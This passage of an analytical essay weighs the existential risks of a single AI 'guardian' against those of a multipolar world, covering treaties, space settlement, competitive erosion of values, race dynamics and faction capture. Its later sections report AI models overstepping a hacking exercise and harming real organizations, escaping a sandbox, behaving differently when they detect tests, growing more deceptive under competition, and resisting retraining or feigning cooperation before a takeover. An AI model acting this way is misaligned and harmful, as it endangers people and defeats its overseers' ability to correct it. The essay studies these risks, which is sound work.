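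Counting reported flaws would not show which half of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve the world has reached. Suppose that AI doubled the number of flaws people reported in a year, and that attackers went on exploiting one in a hundred of them. The number exploited would double too, even though the share stayed the same. On the other hand, people often report flaws so that someone will repair them, and the count wouldn't show how many flaws attackers would have found by themselves.

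### Treaties that AI could help to verify

The Baruch Plan failed partly because neither side would take the first step without being sure of the other. AI might make it easier for rivals to check each other's compliance. An AI inspector could go through a laboratory's records, report only whether the laboratory had broken the rules, and delete everything it had seen. Governments that refuse human inspectors for fear of spies might accept this. AI could also search satellite images and trade records for hidden sites. However, both sides would have to trust the inspector, and it is hard to prove that a rival has not tampered with it.

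How reliable the inspections must be depends on what a cheat could gain. Let B be the benefit of cheating successfully, L the loss from getting caught, and c the chance of getting caught. Cheating doesn't pay if cL is greater than (1 − c)B, or in other words if

c > B / (B + L)

To deter cheating, inspectors need to catch half of all cheats when the benefit of cheating undetected equals the loss from being caught, and 90% when the benefit is nine times the loss. If cheating can win control of the world, no later punishment will matter to the winner, so inspectors have to find the project before it succeeds.

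Rivals might handle some dangerous discoveries responsibly without a treaty. For example, if two competing AI companies in the same country each found a way to break a code that protects the internet, they could warn their government, keep the method secret and help everyone move to a stronger code. This would be easier than arms control, because the companies would answer to the same government and a defence would already exist. But if two companies could make the discovery separately, others might soon make it too, which limits how long secrecy could help.

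A treaty must also last, and one with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has only a 37% chance of surviving a century. Shulman suggests that the same AI police systems could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, which might bring the risk of such wars close to zero. But if no signatory could leave the treaty or overpower the police, the world would be close to having a singleton, much as it would with the joint AI force that Matolcsi proposes.

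### Spreading through space

Ćirković has argued that colonizing space is humanity's only viable prospect for long-term survival. Adding settlements reduces the risk of extinction if disasters strike each one separately. If each of five settlements independently has a 10% chance of dying out in a given century, the chance of losing all five is one in 100,000. But if there is also a 0.1% chance of a disaster that destroys every settlement, such as an attack by a hostile AI, the total risk is about 0.101%, and adding a hundred more settlements would not bring it below 0.1%.

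Thorstad thinks the most important risks are shared between planets. A second planet would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000 per century. A few colonists on Mars probably couldn't stop an AI that had taken over the Earth, and people who could infect everyone on Earth might manage to infect Mars as well. Settlements around other stars would be safer, since a disaster might take years to reach them, but Thorstad expects it will take many millennia to establish them. If the multipolar hazard rate is 1% per century, the guardian in the earlier example would have the lower total risk after 11 centuries.

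Settling space could also create new dangers. Thorstad cites Daniel Deudney and Torres, who have argued that it raises existential risk, for example by contributing to military conflict. Jordan Stone also thinks that interstellar powers would threaten each other. The nearest star is about 4.2 light years away, so a reply to a message sent there would take more than eight years to arrive, which is far too slow to calm a crisis. An attack travelling at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about two weeks after its launch was first seen, so the distance that slows the spread of an epidemic would give little protection against it.

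More settlements also mean more actors. If each settlement had a one-in-a-million chance per century of releasing a weapon that destroyed all the others, the risk per century would be 0.1% with a thousand settlements and 63% with a million. Nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible. If it is, a civilization that spreads without any common authority would get more dangerous as it grew.

### Could central control make the world more vulnerable?

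The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that handing control of technology to a world government could increase existential risk. In his view, most dangerous inventions have an antidote, such as a vaccine for an engineered virus, and a world with many independent inventors is more likely to find it in time. Suppose 100 inventions arrive in random order, one of them a weapon and another its antidote. The weapon comes before the antidote 50% of the time if inventions arrive one at a time, 45% if they arrive in batches of ten, and 25% if they arrive in batches of 50. Faster progress also shortens the wait for an antidote when the weapon comes first.

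A central regulator would sometimes hold back antidotes by mistake, and no independent group could correct the error. Tabarrok also expects a world government to seek dangerous technologies itself, because it would need powerful weapons and surveillance to stay in control. It might suppress harmless inventions that threatened its position. Governments often fail to solve problems within their power, and many even subsidize fossil fuels, so more power would not necessarily lead to better decisions.

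This is a strong argument against the global surveillance state Tabarrok has in mind, but the part about antidotes depends on the generous assumptions that every danger has an antidote and that civilization survives until someone finds it. Bostrom's easy nukes might have no antidote, and a fast enough plague would leave no time to develop one. The batches also have to be very large to help much. A superintelligent guardian might find antidotes faster than any number of human inventors, so it would lose less by restricting those inventors.

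### How low could the risk go?

Risks from different sources add up. If engineered diseases accounted for half of a 1% hazard rate, defences that eliminated that risk would still leave a rate of 0.5%. Defensive technology could plausibly bring the risk from natural disasters close to zero, and perhaps the risk from epidemics too. It is less likely to do so for war between powers with superintelligent AIs, because each side's AIs would also look for ways around the other's defences. Treaties that members can leave would lower the risk of war only while they lasted. Greater wealth could in theory push the total risk towards zero, but only if the powers shared the cost of safety and no longer feared each other enough to race. Space settlement would nearly eliminate the risk of extinction from a natural disaster on one planet, but it would do little about hostile AI and might make war more dangerous.

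A multipolar civilization therefore has a good chance of lowering its hazard rate, but keeping total existential risk close to zero probably requires both strong defences and an agreement that no power can safely break. Making that agreement harder to break also makes the world less multipolar.

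## Would competition erode what survives?

A multipolar civilization could avoid every war, plague and rogue AI and still end badly. If its members must grow to keep up with their rivals, they may gradually give up whatever doesn't help them grow, including much of what makes survival worthwhile. This loss would happen at no particular moment and kill no one, so a hazard rate based on wars and plagues leaves it out.

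### The multipolar trap

Suppose two rival powers each decide whether to reserve some resources for things their people value, such as art, rest and care for the elderly, or to put everything into growth. The table shows how good each outcome is for the first power and then for the second.

| | Second power reserves some | Second power puts everything into growth |
|---|---|---|
| **First power reserves some** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
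| **First power puts everything into growth** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each power does better by putting everything into growth, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a multipolar trap has the same structure with any number of parties. A power that spends more on other things can fall behind slowly. If its economy grows by 2.7% a year while a rival that starts at the same size grows by 3%, its share of their combined output falls from a half to a hundredth in about 1,600 years.

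The blogger Scott Alexander popularized the idea in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which named the trap after an ancient god associated with child sacrifice. In one of the essay's examples, coffee growers discover a pesticide that raises their yields but makes their customers sick. The customers don't know about the pesticide, so growers who refuse to use it lose business to those who do.

AI systems can fall into the same trap. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful.

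Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Moloch Hasn't Won* that people who despair over such examples imagine perfect competition everywhere, while most real competition leaves room for other aims. For example, coffee is not full of poison. Another reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, says that Alexander assumes people are 100% selfish, and argues that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish.

Both replies describe the present well, but a government keeps poison out of coffee, and independent powers have no government above them. Over many centuries, competition might also favour whichever powers were closest to 100% selfish. Alexander hoped for a "Gardener", an entity that would look after human values and keep competition in check. A Gardener would resemble a guardian but do much more than prevent catastrophes.

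### Fitter but joyless

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how far such a process might go. Imagine that people can become "uploads", software copies of human brains. An upload hires one specialized module to do its arithmetic, another to handle language, and finally one to make its decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient and gradually lose ground. Eventually the economy might consist entirely of modules. It would be richer and cleverer than ours, but nobody in it would be conscious to enjoy it. In a milder scenario the workers stay conscious, but the ones who prosper do nothing except work.

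Bostrom thinks the spare time and money most people have today may be temporary. Humans reproduce slowly and often want few children, so economies have grown faster than populations for two centuries. Uploads and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly. A population that doubled every week would be over four quadrillion times as large after a year, and no economy could keep up, even by colonizing space at the speed of light. Unless something limited copying, average income would fall until further copies were unaffordable.

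Bostrom doubts that art and play would survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can maintain. Software has no need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect its abilities directly. Some forms of display are also worthless in themselves. In the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, for example, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

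Bostrom considers two ways to avoid these outcomes. A society could try to stop joyless agents from arising, but it would have to ban most experiments in how to live, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Alternatively, it could change the incentives, for instance by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidizing minds that enjoy life. A single state that did this would lower its own productivity and fall behind states that did not, and some states might drop the policy early because they foresaw this. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could steer evolution, because it would have no outside competitors.

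That follows if joyless agents are fitter, but Bostrom says we have no strong reason to believe either way. He wanted to weaken the assumption that evolution will keep producing things we value, and he succeeded, but the paper doesn't give a probability.

Joyless agents might also be useful. If they cut everyone else's share of the world's resources from 50% to 5% but made the total 20 times as large, everyone else would have twice as much as before. Bostrom mentions robots that own property but have no feelings as a possible example. He is more worried about agents that take over the resources others live on.

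### Burning the cosmic commons

The most detailed model of this kind concerns the settlement of space. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, treats stars and other rich sources of material as oases in a desert. Settlers send out "seeds", which might be tiny probes or large ships. The model works like this:

1. A seed lands at an oasis, builds an economy there and uses it to launch more seeds.
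2. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so the first seed to arrive gets each one.
3. Lineages of settlers differ in how long they stay, how many seeds they launch and how fast those seeds fly. Their descendants tend to behave in the same way.
4. The lineages with the highest average speed reach new oases first. After many generations, they are the only ones left at the frontier.

Suppose two lineages make hops of ten light years at a tenth of the speed of light, so each hop takes 100 years. One stays 50 years at each star before launching its seeds. The other stays 100 years, because it uses some of its resources to live well. After 30,000 years the first lineage is 2,000 light years from home and the second is only 1,500. If they set out in the same direction, the faster lineage takes every good star before the slower one arrives.

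Hanson expresses the frontier strategy as a maximization problem. Let x be the distance between one generation's oasis and the next, and T the time between them. Competition favours whichever strategy makes x/T as large as possible while each colony founds at least one new colony on average. The average number of successful seeds is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony can spend on seeds, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. At the frontier, G is 1. If it were higher, a lineage could give up some of its surplus seeds to move faster, and would pull ahead of the others.

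Frontier settlers use up resources that slower settlers would have kept, because a colony that saved some would have less left for seeds. It would have to wait longer to launch them, or launch slower or flimsier ones, and its descendants would fall behind the frontier. Hanson compares the settlers to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks, because they take only what they can use quickly.

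Two of the model's assumptions matter most here: that no one can reserve empty stars for their future owners, and that no central authority can make everyone slow down. Reserving stars would remove the advantage of arriving first. A central authority could also slow the race, but *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) explains that it would have to act early. While technology near Earth is still improving quickly, later and better ships can overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Once progress slows, settlers with a long enough lead are out of reach because nothing can travel faster than light, so a guardian would have to control departures before progress slows.

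The 2008 version is less bleak about what happens behind the frontier. A lineage can leave a few settlers at some of its oases with hardly any loss of speed. These settlers develop their oasis and later repopulate the empty ones nearby. They can keep what they have because invading a developed oasis takes more resources than it yields. The race would then use up the commons mainly at the frontier, and almost all of the settled universe would be "lively and full". Its character would still not be anyone's choice, since it would depend on the habits of whoever happened to stay behind, and the race would do little to select those habits.

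Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that these assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. One doubt is about the number of generations. Crossing the galaxy in ten-light-year hops takes about 10,000 generations, which gives selection plenty of time to work. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that settlers who travel long distances directly need few generations and limited resources, so competition among them might lead to different strategies.

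### Three ways to stop it

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* groups these scenarios as evolutionary futures, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

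According to Assadi, any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future:

- **A world government** could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. A guardian would have the same power.
- **Strong multilateral coordination** could do the same without a central authority. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them, and each boat moved one spot along every day. They policed the system themselves.
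- **A strong defensive advantage** would let communities ignore their competitors. Before ships could easily reach the Andaman Islands, the hunter-gatherers there had nothing to fear from farmers.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without all three, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who puts each of these at 70% should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 34% or more. To get the minimum below 1% with three equal probabilities, one would have to be about 78% sure that each condition will hold if the ones before it fail. A multipolar civilization has no world government by definition, so only the last two factors apply to it, and at 70% each they give 49%.

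These are probabilities of a future that nobody chose, which need not be bad. They also depend on how much coordination AI makes possible. Assadi discusses "treaty bots", which rivals would build together to enforce their agreements. The rivals would have to trust each other's programming, and a 2015 contest showed how difficult that is. Contestants wrote innocent-looking software for checking that a country was dismantling real nuclear warheads. The winning program contained a hidden flaw that let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead.

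### Could patient powers keep up?

In Hanson's model, settlers who want to live well lose because they spend resources on it along the way. But a civilization that cares about happiness could launch exactly the same seeds as one that cares only about spreading, and wait to enjoy its territory until nobody could take it away. Assadi traces this reply to Carl Shulman in 2012. If the race lasted a million years and the stars could support life for another billion, the delay would use up about a thousandth of the total time.

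The AI researcher Paul Christiano generalized the idea in *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019). Groups can usually copy whatever strategy another group uses to gain influence. So people who start with 99% of the world's resources can hope to end up with about 99% of its long-run influence, even if the remaining 1% belongs to ruthless AIs. In the payoff table, both powers still put everything into growth, but one of them can later use its gains for art and rest.

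Christiano called this an assumption because it can fail in many ways. Patient actors must keep their values while they wait. If a lineage had a one-in-10,000 chance of losing its original purpose in each generation, 37% of such lineages would still have it after 10,000 generations. Careful error correction could make copying far more reliable than that, as Bostrom notes, but minds also change as they learn and grow. Some people can't wait, because they want a good life now for themselves and their children, and they need food and clean air, which their competitors may not need. Someone who cares about suffering is also easier to threaten than someone who doesn't.

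The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this problem in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*. Winning a competition takes power, which is different from goodness, so anyone who trades some goodness for power may improve their odds. Carlsmith thinks this could remain true even if developers could give AIs whatever values they wanted. Values such as beauty or preventing suffering might still lose to those of "locusts", which want only to grow and spread. One commenter on the talk guessed that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, and wanted serious safeguards if defenders in space turned out not to have a large advantage.

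As that guess shows, the patient strategy relies heavily on Assadi's third condition. If territory is easy to hold, good and bad civilizations each keep what they reach first, and the loss is roughly the locusts' share. But if others can easily take it, no civilization can ever stop competing and enjoy what it has.

Trade could reduce the loss further. If locusts care only about how many stars they hold, while their neighbours care mostly about what happens in a few favourite systems, they could agree on a division that both prefer to fighting. Each side would need to have something the other wants and some reason to keep the bargain.

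### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI seizes power and nobody breaks a law. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed humans. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, humans might have little to offer, and organizations that keep relying on them fall behind those that don't.

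The losses may also reinforce each other. Companies that earn most of their money from AI can lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that gets its revenue from those companies has less reason to listen to voters. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a rough precedent, since some of their governments rely little on taxing citizens and give them little say. Norway has plenty of oil and remains a democracy, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that people should secure their rights before they lose their bargaining power.

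Secure property rights would give humans some protection. If humans owned just 1% of an economy a thousand times as large as today's, they would have ten times what the world now produces. But Bostrom warns that more productive agents could take property by force or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. And property rights in distant space don't exist yet. Humans could therefore become very rich for a while without being safe.

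A guardian loyal to human interests could avoid this problem, because it would not need human labour or taxes to protect people. But if people had no way to influence it, it would also be the most complete form of disempowerment.

### Does competition also create what we value?

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) thinks the pessimists have misread evolution. Plankton compete fiercely for the same light and nutrients, but no single species has replaced the others. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specializing against it, so its advantage shrinks and variety survives.

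Human values came out of the same process. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and affection and friendship help people cooperate. Anger at cheats keeps the cheats under control. Rules such as "do not steal" are convenient summaries of what usually works. Competing AIs might develop similar values, under several conditions that Millidge sets out:

- Many agents have roughly equal power.
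- They can gain by working together.
- They communicate well, and remember who has cheated.
- Cheating is possible, so that they need values that discourage it.
- They can't calculate the best action in every case, so they need general rules.

Millidge admits that AIs could fail to meet these conditions. One might become far stronger than the rest. If AIs could read each other's minds, cheating might become impossible and the values that guard against it would no longer be useful. With enough computing power, an AI could work out exactly when betrayal would benefit it, and so not need principles. AIs might also merge into a single "super-mind", which would be a singleton. Millidge hopes that such a mind would have decent values, because it would have to appeal to everyone who joined.

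This is a good reply to the claim that competition destroys all values, but it is less comforting for humans. Cooperation evolved among creatures that could help or harm each other, and people's friendliness to one another has not stopped them from keeping billions of chickens in cages. If AIs become kind to each other because it benefits them, they may still treat humans as we treat chickens. Millidge conceded in another essay that even well-aligned AIs might drift under competition, or lose out to AIs that devote no resources to humans. Another reason to prefer many AIs, according to the same essay, is that people could learn from their mistakes with the early ones and do better with later ones.

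Hanson is more relaxed about this process. *The Past and Future of Good and Evil* suggests that humans first used ideas of right and wrong mainly to suppress violent competition inside their groups, so multilateral coordination is very old, at least on a small scale. In *Earth A Status Report*, Hanson accepts that evolution will keep changing our descendants, including their values where necessary. Hanson also thinks that the settlers at the frontier could find value and happiness in their hard lives.

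### When is erosion an existential catastrophe?

Bostrom's definition requires a permanent and drastic loss of potential. A universe of unconscious machines would clearly qualify, however advanced it was. Endless drudgery that nobody could escape or enjoy would probably qualify too.

It is harder to judge cases where good lives continue but occupy a shrinking share of the universe. Bostrom calls even this outcome a disaster, because the rest of the universe could have supported good lives too. But the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so a civilization confined to 1% of them would still have at least a billion. Whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on if we compare it with what we have now or with what we could have had. A 20% loss, which the commenter on Carlsmith's talk expected, would be enormous in absolute terms but hardly drastic as a proportion.

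In other cases, people today would simply dislike what their descendants became. Hunter-gatherers would probably have rejected farming, and for thousands of years they would have been right about its effects on health. But farming eventually led to a world where most people live longer and are richer than nearly all their ancestors. A guardian that had enforced the values of 1700 would have protected slavery. Our dislike of a future is some evidence against it, but the people living in it might have good reasons to disagree.

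It would help to know whether thoughtful people eventually agree about what matters, a question the research organization Forethought discusses in *Convergence and Compromise*. If people under reasonably good conditions would come to see what is truly valuable and want to promote it, even a world dictator might create a mostly great future. A guardian would then have less reason to lock in today's values and might only need to protect the conditions for reflection. Without such agreement, some people may see progress where others see erosion, so no probability of "erosion" will mean the same thing to everyone.

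For readers who do have a figure in mind for erosion, it adds to the multipolar civilization's one-off risk, alongside the danger from its own AIs. But only the erosion that the guardian would prevent counts in its favor. Besides stopping wars and plagues, it would have to regulate how AIs copy themselves, who may settle which stars, and perhaps how the economy works. If its makers gave it bad values, it could cause the same loss much faster.

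A multipolar civilization may also have time to wait, since it can still create a singleton later if erosion becomes serious. But by then competition might have changed the values of whoever makes the decision, and Hanson's fastest settlers might already be out of reach. Competition among uploads or AIs that copy themselves in days could change those values quickly and force an early decision on Earth. The settlers are a weaker reason to hurry with a guardian, because they probably won't be out of reach until much later. By Hanson's reasoning, that requires both interstellar travel and a slowdown in progress at home.

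## How risky is it to create a guardian?

Building a guardian in a hurry would probably be riskier than taking more time. The 10% establishment risk in earlier examples was only illustrative. The real figure depends mainly on whether the AI has the goals its makers intended, whether a race makes them cut safety work, whether rivals attack the project, and whether a faction seizes it.

### An AI with the wrong goals

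Developers shape an AI's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour that scores well in training, so the AI may learn to do what people want or only to get high scores. Its behaviour can look the same in either case until it meets a situation unlike its training. If an ordinary AI turns out to have learned the wrong goal, people can retrain it. A guardian strong enough to defend its authority against everyone could also refuse retraining, so its makers would have to find the fault before it gained that power.

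AI models still act against their developers' wishes. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

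*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the exercise in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. But it also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so misunderstanding does not fully explain the attacks. Other companies' models gave similar results.

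Most known incidents of AI models acting in unintended ways have been minor. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around restrictions on data, with minimal real-world impact. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because the more serious incidents had made the company less certain.

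A low risk rating for today's models is weak evidence that a guardian would be safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues partly that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment. A guardian would be far more capable than any human, and no human safeguard could overrule it, so only the evidence about the models' goals could apply to it. Outside scrutiny of the report has also been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation organization METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing.

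Evidence about models' goals is getting harder to collect, because models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. The post criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating how this changes the model's behaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026) state in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that alignment is not solved. They also find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

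In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano, who had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. At that speed, Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year. If only a superintelligence could take over, these two figures imply that one built at full speed would do so more than 30% of the time. Over three years, Christiano puts the risk of takeover near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). These are one expert's judgements, and there is no track record to check them against.

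A takeover is also not necessarily a catastrophe. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with their own goals "call the shots" and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A guardian that worked perfectly would fit that definition too. But Christiano evidently has in mind AIs that nobody chose to put in charge, and he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

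### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's hostility, h, is how much it minds losing. At h = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at h = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

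Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × h more than letting a rival win. But there was already a 1/n chance that it would win, and in that case its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

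s = μ / (h × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Two fully hostile teams with μ at 1 would each choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The formulas for this case and for better-informed teams give the following chances:

| Teams | Hostility (h) | Importance of skill (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
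| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking, so a team gains little by cutting corners. Knowing how close rivals are makes things worse, because a leader who sees one close behind has a reason to take more risk. The model assumes that an AI built without any precautions will cause a disaster, so its percentages are not forecasts.

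A race to build a guardian could be especially bad because losing would be permanent. Competitors would see a rival's guardian as almost as bad as a disaster (hostility close to 1), or would rather risk a disaster than live under one (hostility above 1), a case that Armstrong and colleagues left out. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI to avoid falling behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10% risk of disaster from establishing a guardian would be about 33,000 times higher.

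In the model, a team without rivals has no reason to cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour merging teams. If the major powers built a guardian together, they would avoid most of this danger.

Real developers are also more cautious than the model's teams. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August 2026 after an unreleased AI model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's own explanation, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cited early evidence that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. The following month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a joint pause with rival companies, though *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) suggested the companies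 might find it hard to agree.

A careful leader can use its head start for safety work only if nobody steals its results. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's view that AI companies can't yet prevent such theft. If they slowed down, an adversary could take their models or methods and race ahead. Christiano wants them to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which might take six to 12 months.

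### Sabotage and pre-emptive attack

Other states might try to stop a guardian project before it is finished, because they would be in danger if the project lost control of its AI and at its mercy if it kept control. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that any state seeking a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

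The attacks could escalate gradually. A rival might first spy on the project, then get insiders to tamper with its training data or chips. It could then hack the cooling systems or a nearby power plant and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Putting them deep underground would offer some protection, but construction would take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats such a standoff as a possible default, and adds that the threat alone might lead countries to restrain their own projects.

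Deterrence would stop anyone from building a guardian alone if it worked, but its failure could lead to war. Hendrycks and colleagues consider extreme escalation the typical outcome of an American crash programme to build superintelligence. Most wars would not be existential catastrophes, though. In the forecasts described earlier, nuclear specialists put the chance of extinction at about a fifteenth of the chance that nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity. If an attempt to build a guardian had a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war that deadly, the same ratio would add about 1.4 percentage points to the establishment risk.

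Sabotage could also make misalignment more likely. Someone who corrupts training data to make an AI less capable might instead give it strange goals. Hiding a project from attackers also hides it from outside experts who could find its mistakes.

This strategy conflicts somewhat with the race model. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be able to see into each other's data centres, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing a rival's progress usually increases the danger. The conflict is less serious if sabotage is reliable, because a team gains nothing by cutting corners to win a race that its rivals will stop. But sabotage may not be reliable, because states can use satellites to find a data centre but not to detect a better algorithm running inside it.

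Bostrom warned that preventing a singleton can be dangerous too, and bombing a data centre to keep the world multipolar is a clear example. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered a similar attack to cripple China's nuclear programme. A multipolar civilization would have to stop every bid for supremacy for as long as anyone could make one. If there were one bid per decade, and stopping each one carried a 0.2% risk of existential catastrophe, this alone would add about 2% per century to the multipolar hazard rate.

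### Capture by a faction

People who seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. AIs that did those jobs could remove this obstacle. A few people in charge of a guardian's training could make it loyal to themselves, or give it a secret loyalty that inspectors fail to find. They might not need the finished guardian if they had an earlier version that was far ahead of anything their opponents had.

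Any powerful AI project has this problem, but it is extreme for a guardian project because the goal is to create an authority that no one can resist. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could support an unshakable totalitarian regime.

A plot could also let a misaligned AI take over. The plotters would have to trust the AI with a lot of power, and they couldn't ask many people to help supervise it, because most people would oppose the plot. An AI with goals of its own might cooperate until the plotters had removed everyone who could stop it.

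If several governments ran the project together, each could check that the others had not given the guardian a hidden loyalty. But more people would then have access to the AI, which would make it easier to steal.

### Which risks count against a guardian?

Suppose the risk of misalignment is 10%, the risk from war is 1.4%, and the risk of capture by a faction is 3%. The last figure is invented, like the first. If the three are independent, the establishment risk is

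e = 1 − 0.90 × 0.986 × 0.97 ≈ 13.9%

Racing has no separate entry because it adds risk mainly by making misalignment more likely. The total is slightly too high if the dangers tend to occur together, for example when a plot gives a misaligned AI an opportunity to act.

If other people would build superintelligence anyway, with the same 10% risk of misalignment, that 10% cancels out of the comparison. If humanity would otherwise avoid building it, perhaps through a treaty, the whole 13.9% counts against the guardian.

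The next table shows how long a guardian would take to make up for the risk of creating it. It uses the earlier hazard rates of 1% per century for a multipolar civilization and 0.01% for a guardian. The first row could represent a slow, joint project, and the last could represent a race.

| Misalignment risk of the guardian project | Total establishment risk | Break-even if others build superintelligence anyway, with a 10% risk | Break-even if nobody else would build it |
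|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | Ahead from the start | 10 centuries |
| 10% | 13.9% | 4.5 centuries | 15 centuries |
| 20% | 23.5% | 16 centuries | 27 centuries |

A project to create a guardian could be safer than not creating one, even in the first century, if it halved the risk of misalignment. Christiano's estimates are for a world with many developers and no guardian, so they add to the estimated risk of a multipolar civilization. They support creating a guardian only if its makers could do better than those developers. A guardian made with the same methods in the same rush would presumably be just as likely to be misaligned.

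The same chance of misalignment may lead to different levels of risk in the two worlds. A multipolar civilization could start with weaker AIs and correct the faults it found before those AIs became too powerful. If it corrected half of the misaligned AIs in time, its risk would be 5% when the guardian's was 10%.

On the other hand, a multipolar civilization might take the risk several times. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 41%. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a race between developers to global Russian roulette, and think one loss of control could be enough to endanger everyone. One loss might not be enough if the other four developers' AIs could contain the fifth.

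### One superintelligence or many?

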